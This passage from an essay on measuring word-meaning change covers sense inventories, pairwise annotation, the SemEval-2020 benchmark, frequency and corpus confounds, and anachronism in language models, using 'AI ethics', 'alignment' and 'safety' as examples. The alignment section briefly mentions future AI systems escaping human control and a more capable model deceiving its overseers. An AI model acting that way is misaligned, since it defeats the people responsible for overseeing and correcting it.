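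Goworek and Dubossarsky reverse the order by starting with the definitions. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for all the dictionary definitions of each word, then described every use by its distance from each definition. The model wrote an average of 11 definitions per English word but fewer than 4 per German word. The words differed between the languages, but a gap that large suggests the model also divides senses more finely in English. For "AI ethics", a researcher could write the three definitions by hand, which would at least make the choice of senses explicit.

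Language models can also produce synthetic historical examples. Cassotti and Tahmasebi used a version of Meta's Llama model to write sentences that use a word in a given sense and in the style of a given period. Such sentences can help train or test a method where real texts are scarce. For example, a researcher could generate sentences about "AI ethics" in which three senses have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the early set and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in the late set, then check whether clustering recovers a divergence near 0.286 bits. But the sentences would not be evidence of how anyone used the phrase in 2012, and they would probably be clearer than real ones because the model writes each sentence to fit a single sense.

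## Deciding which senses count

The invented shares for the senses of "AI ethics" change by 0.286 bits, but this change disappears if machine conduct and harm count as one sense, even though the texts are the same. Other lists of senses give different results. The last row below splits harm into everyday harm and catastrophe, and assumes that only the later writers discuss catastrophe.

| Senses | Early shares | Later shares | Divergence (bits) |
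|---|---|---|---|
| Machine conduct; professional conduct; harm | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.286 |
| Conduct and effects of machines; professional conduct | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0 |
| Conduct of machines and professionals; harm | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.214 |
| Machine conduct; professional conduct; everyday harm; catastrophe | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.393 |

Merging senses can lower the divergence or leave it unchanged, but never raise it, and splitting them has the opposite effect. Measured drift therefore depends on the sense inventory, the list of senses into which a study sorts the uses of a word. A result of 0.286 bits can't be interpreted fully without that list.

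Real data behave the same way. Schlechtweg, McGillivray and colleagues (2020), in *SemEval-2020 Task 1*, studied the German word *Eintagsfliege*, which means a mayfly and, figuratively, something short-lived. Of 58 uses from the nineteenth century, 12 had one main sense and 45 the other. Of 93 uses from 1946 to 1990, the numbers were 85 and 6. On their scale from 0 to 1, this was a change of 0.66. Merging the two main senses would reduce it to about 0.08. (Their scale uses the square root of the divergence, called the Jensen–Shannon distance, so 0.286 bits would be 0.53.)

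Few people would count an insect and a passing fad as the same sense of a word. But a reasonable person could count the conduct of machines and the harm they do as one sense of "AI ethics", so the list of senses for that term needs to be justified.

### Dictionaries, clusters and experts

A dictionary is the obvious source for a list of senses, because its editors had no stake in the researcher's hypothesis and anyone can look up the definitions. But different dictionaries very often give different sets of senses, as the lexicographer Adam Kilgarriff points out in *What is word sense disambiguation good for?*. Sometimes one set divides the other's senses more finely, but according to *The Grammar of Sense*, two sets may not map onto each other in this way.

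*A Hypothesis-Driven Framework for Detecting Lexical Semantic Change* (Cassotti and Tahmasebi, 2025) gives "gene" as an example of a word whose listed senses differ between dictionaries. WordNet, a dictionary database that language researchers often use, has only the biological sense. The Oxford English Dictionary adds a figurative one, for qualities that people regard as deeply ingrained. A researcher using WordNet would have to count jokes about lacking the self-awareness gene as biology, and so could not find out when people began to make them. A general dictionary is even less help with "AI ethics", because the phrase is recent and the specialists who use it disagree about its meaning.

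Clustering a word's uses by computer avoids this dependence on editors and can find senses that nobody has recorded. Cassotti and Tahmasebi tried it on "theory", "gene" and "force" in two centuries of American English. They computed a contextual vector for each use, grouped the vectors by distance, and had a language model write a definition from one representative use in each cluster.

For "gene", the machine produced eight clusters. Three had definitions that most readers would consider the same sense: a sequence of nucleotides, a unit of heredity and a set of genetic instructions. Others had definitions such as "to go" and came from scanning errors in the old texts. None of the eight was the figurative sense. "Theory" had one dominant cluster and two tiny ones. One of the tiny clusters had the definition "a style of fashion design", which may well refer to the clothing label Theory.

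The clustering had split one sense of "gene" and missed another. It also depends on human choices, since Cassotti and Tahmasebi set the distance at which clusters separate. That distance determines how finely the method divides senses, much as a lexicographer's taste does in a dictionary.

Their own proposal is for an expert to state the senses in advance. The procedure has four steps:

1. The expert writes a definition of each sense that matters to the research question.
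2. Their Llama-based model, called Janus and trained on about 1.2 million example sentences from the OED, writes synthetic examples of each sense for each period.
3. A program averages the vectors of these sentences into a prototype for the sense.
4. The program ranks the real uses from each period by their similarity to the prototype, and the expert reads the best matches.

This method suits historians, who usually have a question in mind and don't want to read thousands of passages to answer it. Researchers can inspect the definitions, and Cassotti and Tahmasebi suggest that these could include a word's connotations, which would let a researcher study when a sense became more positive. They tested the method with OED definitions of senses that clustering had missed. For the figurative sense of "gene", the best matches from the 1800s were again scanning errors, but by 1950 the matches included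 a passage about someone who "got all the family's genes for music".

A ranking can mislead because it always has a top entry, even when the sense does not occur in the period. For the mathematical sense of "theory", the best match for 1800 mentions Fourier's *Theory of Universal Unity*, which is by the utopian socialist Charles Fourier, not the mathematician Joseph Fourier. Its similarity score was 0.976, the second highest of the five periods. The best match for 2000 refers to "bio-informational theory", a theory in psychology. None of the five sentences that Cassotti and Tahmasebi print is clearly about mathematics, yet they take the high scores as a sign that the mathematical sense was stable.

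For "AI ethics", a list of senses from experts is probably still the best starting point, provided that the researcher also reads a random sample of uses and allows the answer "none of these". Without that option, uses that fit none of the listed senses would still be assigned to one of them.

In *I don't believe in word senses* (1997), Kilgarriff argued that the basic objects are the recorded uses of a word, which people group into senses according to their purposes, so "word senses exist only relative to a task". On this view, choosing between dictionary, cluster and expert means choosing between purposes. A dictionary editor wants to help general readers and a historian of AI wants to explain a dispute, so there is no reason to expect them to list the same senses.

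### Judging pairs of uses

Annotators can also judge meaning without a list of senses. In the Diachronic Usage Relatedness (DURel) procedure, they see two sentences containing the same word and rate how closely the two uses are related in meaning, from 1 (unrelated) through 2 (distantly related) and 3 (closely related) to 4 (identical). They can decline to rate a pair if they cannot decide.

*The DURel Annotation Tool* (Schlechtweg, Virk and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with six uses of "arm". The three from the earlier period are about a vein in someone's arm, a person within reach of an arm, and taxes to pay for arms and ammunition. Of the three from the later period, two are about an arm of the sea and one is about the arm of the Statue of Liberty. Each use becomes a point in a graph, and the rating of each pair of uses becomes the weight of the line between their points. If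 several annotators rated the same pair, the weight is the median of their ratings.

A program then groups the uses into senses. It subtracts 2.5 from every weight, so ratings of 3 and 4 become positive and ratings of 1 and 2 become negative. It adds a penalty whenever two uses with a positive weight are in different groups or two uses with a negative weight are in the same group. The penalty is the absolute value of the weight. The program searches for the grouping with the smallest total penalty. A single wrong rating has little effect because the other ratings of the same uses can outweigh it.

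For "arm", this gives three groups: the body part (including the statue's), the weapons and the arm of the sea. The weapon sense occurs only in the earlier period and the sea sense only in the later one. Six sentences are too few to draw conclusions about English.

An earlier version of DURel compared average ratings between periods without grouping uses by sense. According to *Comparing Annotation Frameworks for Lexical Semantic Change*, this could make a word with several senses look like a word whose senses had changed. Average pairwise distance between vectors has the same fault. The graph largely solves this problem because it lets researchers compare each sense's share of uses between periods.

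The inventory now comes from the annotators' ratings, which is an improvement on a list that one researcher made up. But the choice to cut at 2.5 also affects which uses count as the same sense. Suppose one use of "AI ethics" is about how a care robot should behave and another is about harm from hiring software. If annotators rate all such pairs 3 ("closely related"), pairs within a sense 4, and pairs that mix professional conduct with another sense 2, the program will merge machine conduct with harm and the measured change will be zero. If they instead rate the pairs that mix machine conduct with harm 2 ("distantly related"), the program will keep three senses and the change will be 0.286 bits.

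Very small groups are also hard to interpret. *RuDSI* (2022), which describes a Russian dataset made in a similar way, notes that a group with a single use may be a rare sense or an error. This matters for a study of change because a new sense may start out as one or two odd uses.

Computers can also supply the ratings, but the results so far vary widely from word to word. In the "arm" example, the program XL-LEXEME merged the body part with the weapons. Schlechtweg and colleagues also tested it on 18 Swedish words, with 50 sentences each, and compared its groupings with a lexicographer's. They used the adjusted Rand index, on which 1 means identical groupings and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The average was 0.343. Two words scored 1, but eight scored zero or slightly less. The lexicographer still found the groupings helpful for revising a dictionary, where a person checks every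 suggestion.

### How far annotators agree

If two people sort the same uses into different senses, at least one of them is not measuring what the researcher had in mind. The usual check, when coders assign items to fixed categories, is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which two coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the coders agree only as often as they would by chance.

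Suppose two coders each sort 100 early uses of "AI ethics" by sense. Each assigns 60 to machine conduct, 30 to professional conduct and 10 to harm, and they agree on 90. Chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.46) / 0.54, or 0.81, which most researchers would consider good.

Suppose that all ten disagreements are between machine conduct and harm. Merging these senses would raise kappa to 1 but erase the change the study was meant to measure. A high kappa shows that coders can apply an inventory consistently, but the easiest inventory to apply may be too coarse for the question. A low kappa is more informative because it suggests that the distinction between two senses is unclear, at least to the coders.

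DURel studies need a different measure of agreement because their annotators rate pairs on a scale. Ordinary kappa would treat ratings of 3 and 4 as no closer than ratings of 1 and 4. Schlechtweg, McGillivray and colleagues instead report Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similarly two annotators order the pairs. Its values can't be compared directly with kappa values.

Rank correlation doesn't measure whether annotators give the same ratings, which matters here. If one annotator rates three pairs 1, 2 and 3, and another rates them 2, 3 and 4, their correlation is 1, though they never give any pair the same rating. Their ratings of the middle pair, 2 and 3, also fall on opposite sides of the program's boundary between senses.

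### SemEval-2020 and its critics

The SemEval-2020 benchmark applies DURel on a large scale. It covers 37 English, 48 German, 40 Latin and 31 Swedish words. For the three modern languages, the organisers sampled up to 100 uses of each word from each of two periods. Rating every pair of 200 uses would have meant 19,900 judgements per word, so they selected pairs over several rounds. Annotators still made about 100,000 judgements, which took roughly 1,000 hours and cost about €20,000, twice the original budget.

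Agreement between annotators was moderate, with average correlations over all rounds of 0.52 for English, 0.60 for German and 0.58 for Swedish. The English figure was 0.69 in the first round and fell partly because the organisers sent disputed uses back for more ratings, which made later pairs harder. *A Wind of Change* (2019) gives an average of 0.66 for the original DURel dataset of 22 German words. Trained native speakers often disagree about how close two uses are in meaning, even for ordinary, uncontested words.

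Latin has no native speakers, and the annotators said they had to translate the passages before they could compare them. The organisers therefore asked them to rate each use against dictionary definitions, with only one annotator per word. As a result, the Latin scores depend partly on which senses the dictionary lists, while the scores for the other three languages are based on ratings of pairs of uses. All four languages still count equally towards a system's average.

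The benchmark also uses two definitions of change. In the yes-or-no task, a word counts as changed if it gained or lost a sense. For the modern languages, that sense must occur at most twice in the sample from one period and at least five times in the other. In the ranking task, a graded score measures how far the shares of all senses moved. The Swedish word *ledning* gained a sense with 14 uses, so it counts as changed, but its graded score is only 0.34. *Eintagsfliege* scores 0.66 but counts as unchanged because both of its main senses occur in both periods. A shift in which sense of "AI ethics" dominates would also be a change in shares, which a yes-or-no test could miss.

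Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, criticize the benchmark for treating change in meaning as change in a sense inventory. They argue that researchers construct such an inventory from usage and can't observe it in a corpus. The official answers therefore reflect the annotators' uncertainty, the clustering method and the cut-offs as well as the history of the words. They also object that meaning often changes gradually, through uses that lie between established senses, and that a comparison of two periods can't show when a change began or whether it reversed.

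The best example from Phan-Tat and colleagues is the German noun *Seminar*. The official annotations list no gained or lost sense for it and rank it only 39th of 48 for degree of change. In an earlier study of grammatical relations, Phan-Tat and colleagues found that the nouns *Seminar* depends on had changed almost completely, with a divergence of 0.926. Early on, these included the words for "teacher" and "director"; later, they included the word for "participant". They concluded that *Seminar* had gone from meaning an institution to meaning a course, and that the annotators had missed this.

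They are probably right about the usage. Their method can raise false alarms, and it ranked the English noun "face" too high because of phrases such as "face value" and "face cream". But a seminar with a director sounds like an institution, and a seminar with participants sounds like a course. *Seminar* was also among the three German words that were hardest for the competing systems to rank. An incorrect official rank would explain that, but there are other possible explanations.

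But the annotators may have been careful. An institution that teaches and a course taught there are connected, so someone could reasonably rate them 3, "closely related". The program would then put both uses in one sense and find no change. In that case the two sides disagree only about whether *Seminar* has one sense or two, not about how people used it.

Some of the other faults are plain errors. In the English data, the software often labelled verbs as nouns, so a passage about sailing round an island without landing counted as a use of the noun "land". Such mistakes could affect the official scores. Phan-Tat and colleagues also estimate that, with only 37 English words, a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about 0.21 to 0.71.

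They still call the benchmark a "useful but partial test bed" and recommend adding to it instead of dropping it. That seems fair, since nobody has a better way to compare dozens of methods on the same words, and the organisers published their procedure in enough detail for others to find its weak points. But a good score shows that a method can reproduce one particular way of dividing senses, so it is a weaker recommendation for studying a word whose users divide its senses differently.

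### Three aims called "alignment"

AI researchers use "alignment" in more than one sense. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three aims called "AI alignment". For each aim, they ask what people are trying to align and what they are trying to align it with.

*Task reliability* means that a system does what its developers or users want. A language model that follows instructions and an image model that writes accurate captions are both aligned in this sense. *Social judiciousness* means that a system doesn't create or worsen undesirable social trends. A recommendation system that maximizes clicks as intended, but also makes people more polarized, is aligned in the first sense but not the second. *Takeover avoidance* concerns future systems that might pursue their own goals and escape human control.

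Jha and colleagues argue that these aims compete. Reducing how often a model makes things up serves social judiciousness, because the model spreads less misinformation. Someone worried about an AI takeover may object that the same change makes the model more competent, and perhaps better at deceiving the people who oversee it.

Jha and colleagues also report that the phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016, in the takeover sense, and that others later adopted it for other purposes. Measured with their three senses, this is a large change. If all uses once had the takeover sense and the three senses are now equally common, the divergence is 0.46 bits. The even split is invented, since they don't count uses. A researcher who defined alignment as "making AI act in accordance with human values" could put nearly all of the same uses in one sense and find hardly any change.

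Jha and colleagues reject such a unified definition. They argue that no single ideal can cover two aims if a measure can advance one and set back the other. The argument is weaker than they suggest. A drug can help the heart and damage the kidneys, yet "health" covers both organs, and doctors weigh one effect against the other. Because the aims can conflict, it makes practical sense to distinguish them in a study, but the conflict doesn't settle whether they belong to one concept or several.

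Jha and colleagues anticipate the complaint that their paper has no data, such as keyword counts or surveys, and reply that a researcher must sort out the concepts before counting anything. That is true of any count of senses, but it also means that a researcher cannot easily use the count to correct the sorting, because a use that fits none of the three aims has no category. They admit that their list is incomplete, and mention "bidirectional alignment", in which humans and AI systems adapt to each other, as a possible exception.

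### Several meanings of "safety"

Engineers had a definition of "safety" well before AI researchers took up the word. In system safety engineering, according to Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), it means preventing a system from harming its surroundings, usually to protect lives, the environment or assets. Khlaaf contrasts it with a system requirement, which describes what the system is supposed to do. For example, a system requirement may tell a self-driving car to move into the correct lane before a turn, but a safety requirement would forbid the move if it forced another driver to brake or swerve hard.

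On this definition, a system can do exactly what its makers intended and still be unsafe. Khlaaf therefore holds that alignment with human values is a requirement, not a form of safety, and that equating the two lets developers avoid responsibility for harm. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) extends this criticism to defence and adds that safety can be assessed only in a particular context of use.

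Many AI researchers use "AI safety" to mean preventing catastrophes that future systems might cause. Others use it more broadly, to mean preventing any harm from AI. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) trace the term from early worries about superintelligence to the 2025 International AI Safety Report, where it also covers malicious use by people. They would restrict "safety" to unintended harm and call protection against deliberate attacks "security".

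Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend the umbrella sense. They distinguish the concept people believe they are using from the one that guides how they apply a word. Many AI safety researchers would accept that their field is about preventing harm from AI, but they often treat work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal. A researcher who collects definitions of "AI safety" will therefore mostly find the umbrella sense, while one who examines which projects people call "safety" may find the catastrophic one. How people label projects is usually better evidence of meaning in use, but the gap between the two senses is also a finding.

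Applying these definitions to a few kinds of work shows that they overlap only partly. The engineering column follows a strict version that Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe and reject, in which AI safety is a branch of safety engineering and includes only work that uses that field's methods.

| Kind of work | Any harm | Catastrophe | Engineering methods | Unintended harm only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
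| Auditing hiring software for racial bias | Yes | No | Depends on the audit | Yes |
| Stopping terrorists from using a model to make weapons | Yes | Yes | Depends on the approach | No |
| Arguing philosophically that advanced AI would seek power | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Detecting inputs that a self-driving car was not designed for | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Even the broadest of these senses, Harding and Kirk-Giannini's, excludes work on whether a powerful system is legitimate and work on justice for people it has already harmed, because neither is mainly about preventing harm. Much of that work would count as AI ethics.

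### When the parties dispute the word

A researcher who lists every sense that anyone uses still has to decide which senses are distinct, and that choice can favor one side of a dispute. For "safety", the list could have separate entries for everyday harm and catastrophe. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the line between the two is arbitrary and that researchers on both sides should belong to one field, so separate entries would conflict with their view before the counting starts. A single entry would conflict with the view of people who think catastrophic risk needs its own field.

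The disagreement matters in practice because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out, the boundaries of a field influence what its members read, who gets funding and whom politicians treat as experts. They ask which concept of AI safety would be best to have, an approach philosophers call conceptual engineering. Jha and colleagues likewise advise researchers on how to use "alignment". These writers are useful guides to the possible senses, but they are also parties to the dispute. If Kilgarriff is right that senses depend on purposes, people who use a word for different purposes will divide it into different senses, and there may be no neutral list for a researcher to find.

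Some inventories are still better than others. An inventory is bad if it includes scanning errors as senses or if trained coders cannot apply it consistently. It is also doubtful if it merges uses that the writers of the texts carefully distinguish. If several reasonable inventories pass these tests, the best course is to run the analysis with each and publish all the results.

Raw judgements make it much easier to test other ways of grouping uses into senses. *NorDiaChange* (2022), a Norwegian dataset built with DURel, includes all its annotators' ratings so that others can group the uses "in any preferred way". A reader who distrusts the cut-off of 2.5 can move it and check whether a word still appears to have changed.

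If the senses are stated in advance, a researcher can label each use from the most detailed list that any party needs and then merge the labels in different ways. For "AI ethics", the four senses in the opening table would give a divergence of 0.393 bits. Merging everyday harm with catastrophe would lower it to 0.286, and merging both with machine conduct would lower it to 0. Merging never raises the divergence, so the most detailed list gives an upper limit for every list made by merging its labels. A reader who rejects one merger can still use the rest of the study.

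Merging senses from a single list doesn't work when the rival definitions use different criteria. The catastrophic sense of "safety" depends on how severe a harm is, Lin and colleagues' sense depends on whether anyone intended it, and the strict engineering sense depends on the methods used. A researcher could instead label each use separately for severity, intent and method, and apply the competing definitions afterwards. That triples the work, and many short passages will not contain enough information for all three labels.

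Researchers should also choose the inventories before seeing the results, because with enough ways to merge and split senses, they can usually find one inventory in which "AI safety" has changed a great deal and another in which it has barely changed.

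## Telling a change of meaning from a change of topic, source or model

A measured shift in "AI ethics" can appear under every reasonable way of dividing the phrase's senses and still have little to do with meaning. The phrase may have become more common, or the corpus may contain different kinds of writing in each period. People may have been discussing new events, and the older texts may contain scanning errors. Word vectors also depend partly on chance, and a language model may assign present-day meanings to old passages. Researchers can test each of these explanations, often by repeating the measurement in cases where the meaning cannot have changed.

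### Frequency and chance

Two samples of a word's uses rarely match exactly, and small samples differ most. Umarova, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Current Semantic-change Quantification Methods Struggle with Discovery in the Wild*, give the example of a word with two equally common senses that occurs once in each of two periods. The two occurrences have a 50 percent chance of differing in sense, which would make the word seem to have changed completely. If the word occurs 1,000 times in each period, both senses will almost certainly appear in each.

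These chance differences shrink as a phrase becomes more common, which can make its meaning look increasingly stable. If "AI ethics" had three senses whose shares never changed, the average measured Jensen–Shannon divergence between consecutive years would still fall from about 0.04 bits at 20 uses a year to about 0.0004 bits at 2,000.

Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017), in *Outta Control*, tested whether an effect of this kind explained the proposed laws of semantic change, such as the law that frequent words change more slowly. They reasoned that the evidence for a real law should disappear, or at least weaken, in a corpus where no word can have changed its meaning. They made two such control corpora from the English fiction in Google Books. For one, they shuffled five-word snippets from 1900 to 1999 among the ten decades, so that every "decade" contained text from the whole century.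 For the other, they drew 30 random samples from 1999 alone.

Frequent words still seemed to change more slowly in the samples from 1999. The correlation between frequency and apparent change was −0.915 for vectors of raw counts, −0.295 for PMI vectors and −0.793 for PMI vectors compressed with SVD. Compression strengthened the correlation again because it distorts the vectors of rare words more than those of common ones. Dubossarsky and colleagues found similar results for word2vec.

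In the full century of fiction, the correlation for compressed vectors was −0.748 with the real dates and −0.747 with the shuffled ones. The results of a statistical model that allowed for differences between individual words were slightly more consistent with a real effect. The table shows the share of the variation in change scores that the model explained. The last two rows include frequency as well as the named property.

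| Proposed law | Real dates | Shuffled dates |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent words change more slowly | 67% | 56% |
| Words with more senses change faster | 68% | 60% |
| Typical members of a category (a robin among birds) change more slowly | 65% | 60% |

Frequency probably has a small effect. With uncompressed PMI vectors, which suffer less from the distortion, frequency explained 8 percent of the variation with the real dates and none with the shuffled ones. The number of senses added almost nothing because it overlaps heavily with frequency. The effect described by the law about typical words, which two of the three researchers helped propose in 2015, was real but much weaker. The shuffled corpus removes most of the evidence for these laws without refuting them.

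Dubossarsky and colleagues also proved that some apparent change is unavoidable. If x and y are vectors of length 1 from two independent samples of the same word's uses, the expected cosine distance between them is

E[1 − x · y] = Σ Var(xᵢ)

The right-hand side is the sum of the random variation in each entry of the vector, so it is above zero for any word that varies at all. A distance of 0.2 for "AI ethics" is therefore hard to interpret until the researcher knows what distance two random samples from a single period would give.

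### Random starts and types of model

Word2vec starts from random vectors, so two runs on the same corpus can give different results. In *Conceptual Change and Distributional Semantic Models*, Sommerauer and Fokkens (2019) examined what this means for studying how the concept of racism changed in the twentieth century. Scholars describe a move from an "old" racism, which ranked groups by supposed biology, to a "new" one that appeals to differences of culture. Sommerauer and Fokkens turned this account into 47 predictions about pairs of words. For example, "cultural" and "values" should have moved closer together, and "racial" and "inferior" further apart.

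The first test used ready-made word2vec vectors, as many historians would do. According to the complete table of results, seven word pairs in COHA, the balanced corpus of American English, moved significantly in the predicted direction and seven in the opposite direction. In Google Books, six moved as predicted and nine the other way. Only "cultural" and "values" moved as predicted in both. A researcher who reported only the confirmed predictions could have made a persuasive case from either corpus.

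Other kinds of vectors built from the same text also gave different results. In Google Books, "cultural" and "inferior" moved apart in the word2vec and SVD vectors but closer together in the PMI vectors. When Sommerauer and Fokkens listed a word's 25 nearest neighbours with each method, only two to five words appeared in all three lists.

They then trained word2vec three times on each of three decades of COHA, changing only the random start. Of the 25 nearest neighbours of "racial", the three runs had 11 in common for the 1900s, 14 for the 1950s and 18 for the 1990s. They link the greater stability to the larger amount of text, but the amount grew only from 25.7 to 33.2 million words. "Racial" may also have become more common, which would have given the program more examples to learn from.

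A stable result can still be misleading, so Sommerauer and Fokkens also used control words, which should not show the predicted change. The similarity between "races" and "immigrants" in COHA changed over the century, apparently in line with the theory, but the similarity between "races" and "nurse" changed in much the same way. The shift may therefore reflect a change in words for people in general, or in how often "races" means sporting contests.

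Other kinds of vectors supported only two of the five main findings: that "cultures" had moved closer to "values", and that the neighbours of "racial" increasingly included words for discussing racism, such as "discrimination". Sommerauer and Fokkens concede that experts on race might have chosen better words. A poor choice of words could explain failed predictions, but not why the same words in the same corpus gave contradictory results.

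### Changing sources and subjects

The contents of a corpus can change even if nobody uses words differently. Hengchen, Tahmasebi and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for computational lexical semantic change*, note that a large collection of eighteenth-century texts contains many editions of the Bible. They cite a case in which a single book completely changed the interpretation of a topic. Many corpora also grow over time, partly because some books are easier to scan than others, and this can add words that were already in the language.

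Suppose a corpus contains articles from philosophy and policy journals. In both periods, philosophers use "AI ethics" to mean machine conduct in 70 percent of cases, professional conduct in 20 percent and harm in 10 percent. For policy writers, the shares are 10, 20 and 70 percent. If philosophy journals supply 90 percent of the early uses but only 20 percent of the later ones, the overall share of machine conduct falls from 64 to 22 percent, and the share of harm rises from 16 to 58 percent. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two periods is about 0.17 bits, although neither group has changed its usage.

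A study can control for this by comparing the periods within each kind of journal, or by weighting the uses so that each kind counts equally in both periods. In this example, the divergence would then be zero. But weighting also removes a real change if policy writers made harm the dominant sense of the phrase by joining the discussion. A study should therefore report both the weighted figure, which shows whether existing groups changed their usage, and the unweighted one, which shows whether readers would meet a different mix of senses.

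Contextual vectors don't solve this problem. Kutuzov, Velldal and Øvrelid (2022), in *Contextualized language models for semantic change detection*, trained ELMo, a forerunner of BERT, on COHA texts from the 1960s to the 2000s. They scored 690 words for change between each decade and the next by averaging two measures, PRT and APD. None of the ten highest scores belonged to a word with a textbook change of meaning. These are some of the causes they found by reading the passages.

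| Word | Decades compared | Likely cause of the high score |
|---|---|---|
| "banish" | 1980s–1990s | A character called Banish in a 1996 novel |
| "mg" | 1980s–1990s | Recipes that list milligrams of cholesterol |
| "indirectly" | 1990s–2000s | A long 1990s article on who held which shares "directly and indirectly" |
| "traditionally" | 1990s–2000s | Fewer uses before adjectives, as in "traditionally male", in the 1990s |
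| "progressive" | 1990s–2000s | Contexts that vary widely in every decade |

A word that gained a real new sense could also get an unremarkable score. When "cell" came to mean a mobile phone, its score was 0.695, slightly below the average of about 0.70 for all words and decades. A ranking by score would have put "cell" behind many words that had not changed.

Kutuzov and colleagues admit that some of these cases count as errors only on certain views of meaning. If a sense is just a cluster of uses, "indirectly" did briefly gain a new one from the article on shareholdings. A historian of "AI ethics" would probably want a stricter test, because otherwise a burst of articles about one company's ethics board would count as a new sense. A simple precaution is to limit the number of uses taken from any one document. For words like "progressive", Kutuzov and colleagues suggest comparing random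 subsets from the same period. If these differ as much as two periods do, the score is not evidence of change.

Errors in preparing the text can produce false patterns that are equally convincing. In COHA's 1980s texts, an extra space often separates "don" from the rest of "don't", and PRT ranked "don" among the most changed words. Scanning software can also misread "AI" as the name "Al". If this happens mainly in older papers, a search will miss some early uses of "AI ethics", perhaps more from some journals than others. Researchers can check a sample against images of the original pages and search for likely misreadings.

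News is harder to remove because it really changes what people write about. In an example from Umarova and colleagues, the words around "Torres" changed when the footballer Fernando Torres left Liverpool for another club, but the name still referred to the same person. Similarly, "AI ethics" could appear near "ChatGPT" after 2022 without acquiring a new sense. A researcher can check whether "AI research" moved towards "ChatGPT" by a similar amount in the same publications. If it did, the movement probably reflects news about AI rather than a change specific to "AI ethics".

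### Searching a whole vocabulary

These false alarms matter less in standard tests, where researchers choose a short list of words in advance, usually a mix of words suspected of changing and stable words for comparison. Umarova and colleagues instead tested whether the methods could find changed words in a large vocabulary. They used the English SemEval texts and a Reddit forum about Liverpool Football Club, comparing the forum's posts from 2011–2013 with those from 2017.

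For each method, annotators checked the 15 highest-scoring words, leaving out proper names. They compared small groups of sentences from the two periods and judged whether the main sense had changed. All the methods below use BERT. The substitutes method uses it to predict which words could replace the target word in each sentence, then compares the predictions between periods. The last column shows the results after adjusting each word's score against those of similarly frequent words.

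| Method | SemEval texts | Liverpool forum | Liverpool forum, adjusted for frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vectors | 93% | 20% | 40% |
| Clusters | 93% | 53% | 47% |
| Substitutes | 80% | 40% | 20% |

Each list has only 15 words, so 20 percent is three words and 53 percent is eight, which makes the differences between methods uncertain. The gap between the two collections is much clearer. Many words had time to change meaning over a century, while a few years of football talk mostly brought new players, matches and jokes. AI research resembles the forum because its subjects change quickly and researchers share a specialist vocabulary.

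The methods also ranked known changes poorly. Umarova and colleagues took the 15 words in each collection that earlier annotators had considered most changed. A perfect ranking would give them an average position of 8. The best average was 351 for the forum and 3,405 for the SemEval texts. Many of the words ranked higher in the SemEval texts may also have changed, but probably not thousands.

A method can do well on a test list with equal numbers of changed and unchanged words, yet flag mostly unchanged words in a full vocabulary if few of its words have changed. Suppose a method detects 90 percent of changed words and wrongly flags 5 percent of unchanged ones. On a test list of 50 changed and 50 unchanged words, about 95 percent of the words it flags will have changed. In a vocabulary of 10,000 words of which 100 have changed, it will flag 90 changed words and 495 unchanged ones, so only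 about 15 percent of the flagged words will have changed.

Statistical tests help only partly. Umarova and colleagues tried a permutation test, as Zichert and colleagues did for "virtual". For averaged vectors, it raised the share of correct words at the top of the forum list from 20 to 53 percent. But it also rejected four of the 15 known changes, and on the SemEval texts the share fell from 93 to 73 percent. Even when the test rules out chance as the cause of a difference, the cause may be a new subject rather than a new meaning.

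### Anachronism in language models

Most of these problems make change look larger than it is, but a language model trained mainly on recent text can make it look smaller. If the model treats "AI ethics" in a 1995 article as a reference to biased algorithms, the early and later uses will look more alike than they were.

A modern language model can still produce recognizably modern prose when prompted to imitate the past. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. A second model estimated when each continuation had been written. Its estimates for GPT-4o's continuations peaked in the twenty-first century, even when the prompt included 20 examples of period prose. Further training on about 2,000 period passages produced continuations that fooled the second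 model almost completely. In a separate test, however, experts who saw one real passage and three imitations picked the real one 56 percent of the time and the imitation from a specially trained model 30 percent of the time. Guessing would pick each passage 25 percent of the time.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may imitate old prose better. Imitating a style is also a different task from recognising a word's sense. Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, tested the recognition of word senses more directly. They trained small models from scratch on English texts from five periods between 1750 and 1940, and compared them with a modern Llama model further trained on the same texts. Each model had to complete sentences missing a word whose sense the Oxford English Dictionary had dated.

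Fittschen and colleagues measured leakage by testing models on sentences that use a word in a sense from after the period being modeled. They counted how often the right word was among a model's top 100 predictions, then divided that share by the share for senses that already existed, because a better model will get more of both right. A model that gets 30 percent of the later senses and 60 percent of the older ones would score 0.5. The retrained modern models leaked more than the ones trained from scratch. For 1750–1820, the retrained model's top prediction for one sentence was "pound", in a sense that involves cars. The model trained only on texts from that period gave the word a very low probability.

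A model can guess correctly without leakage. The model trained from scratch also ranked "silver", in the sense of a silver medal, fairly high, probably because the sentence mentioned gold. But models trained from scratch did worse on a grammar test, scoring between 0.70 and 0.74, compared with 0.81 to 0.84 for the retrained models.

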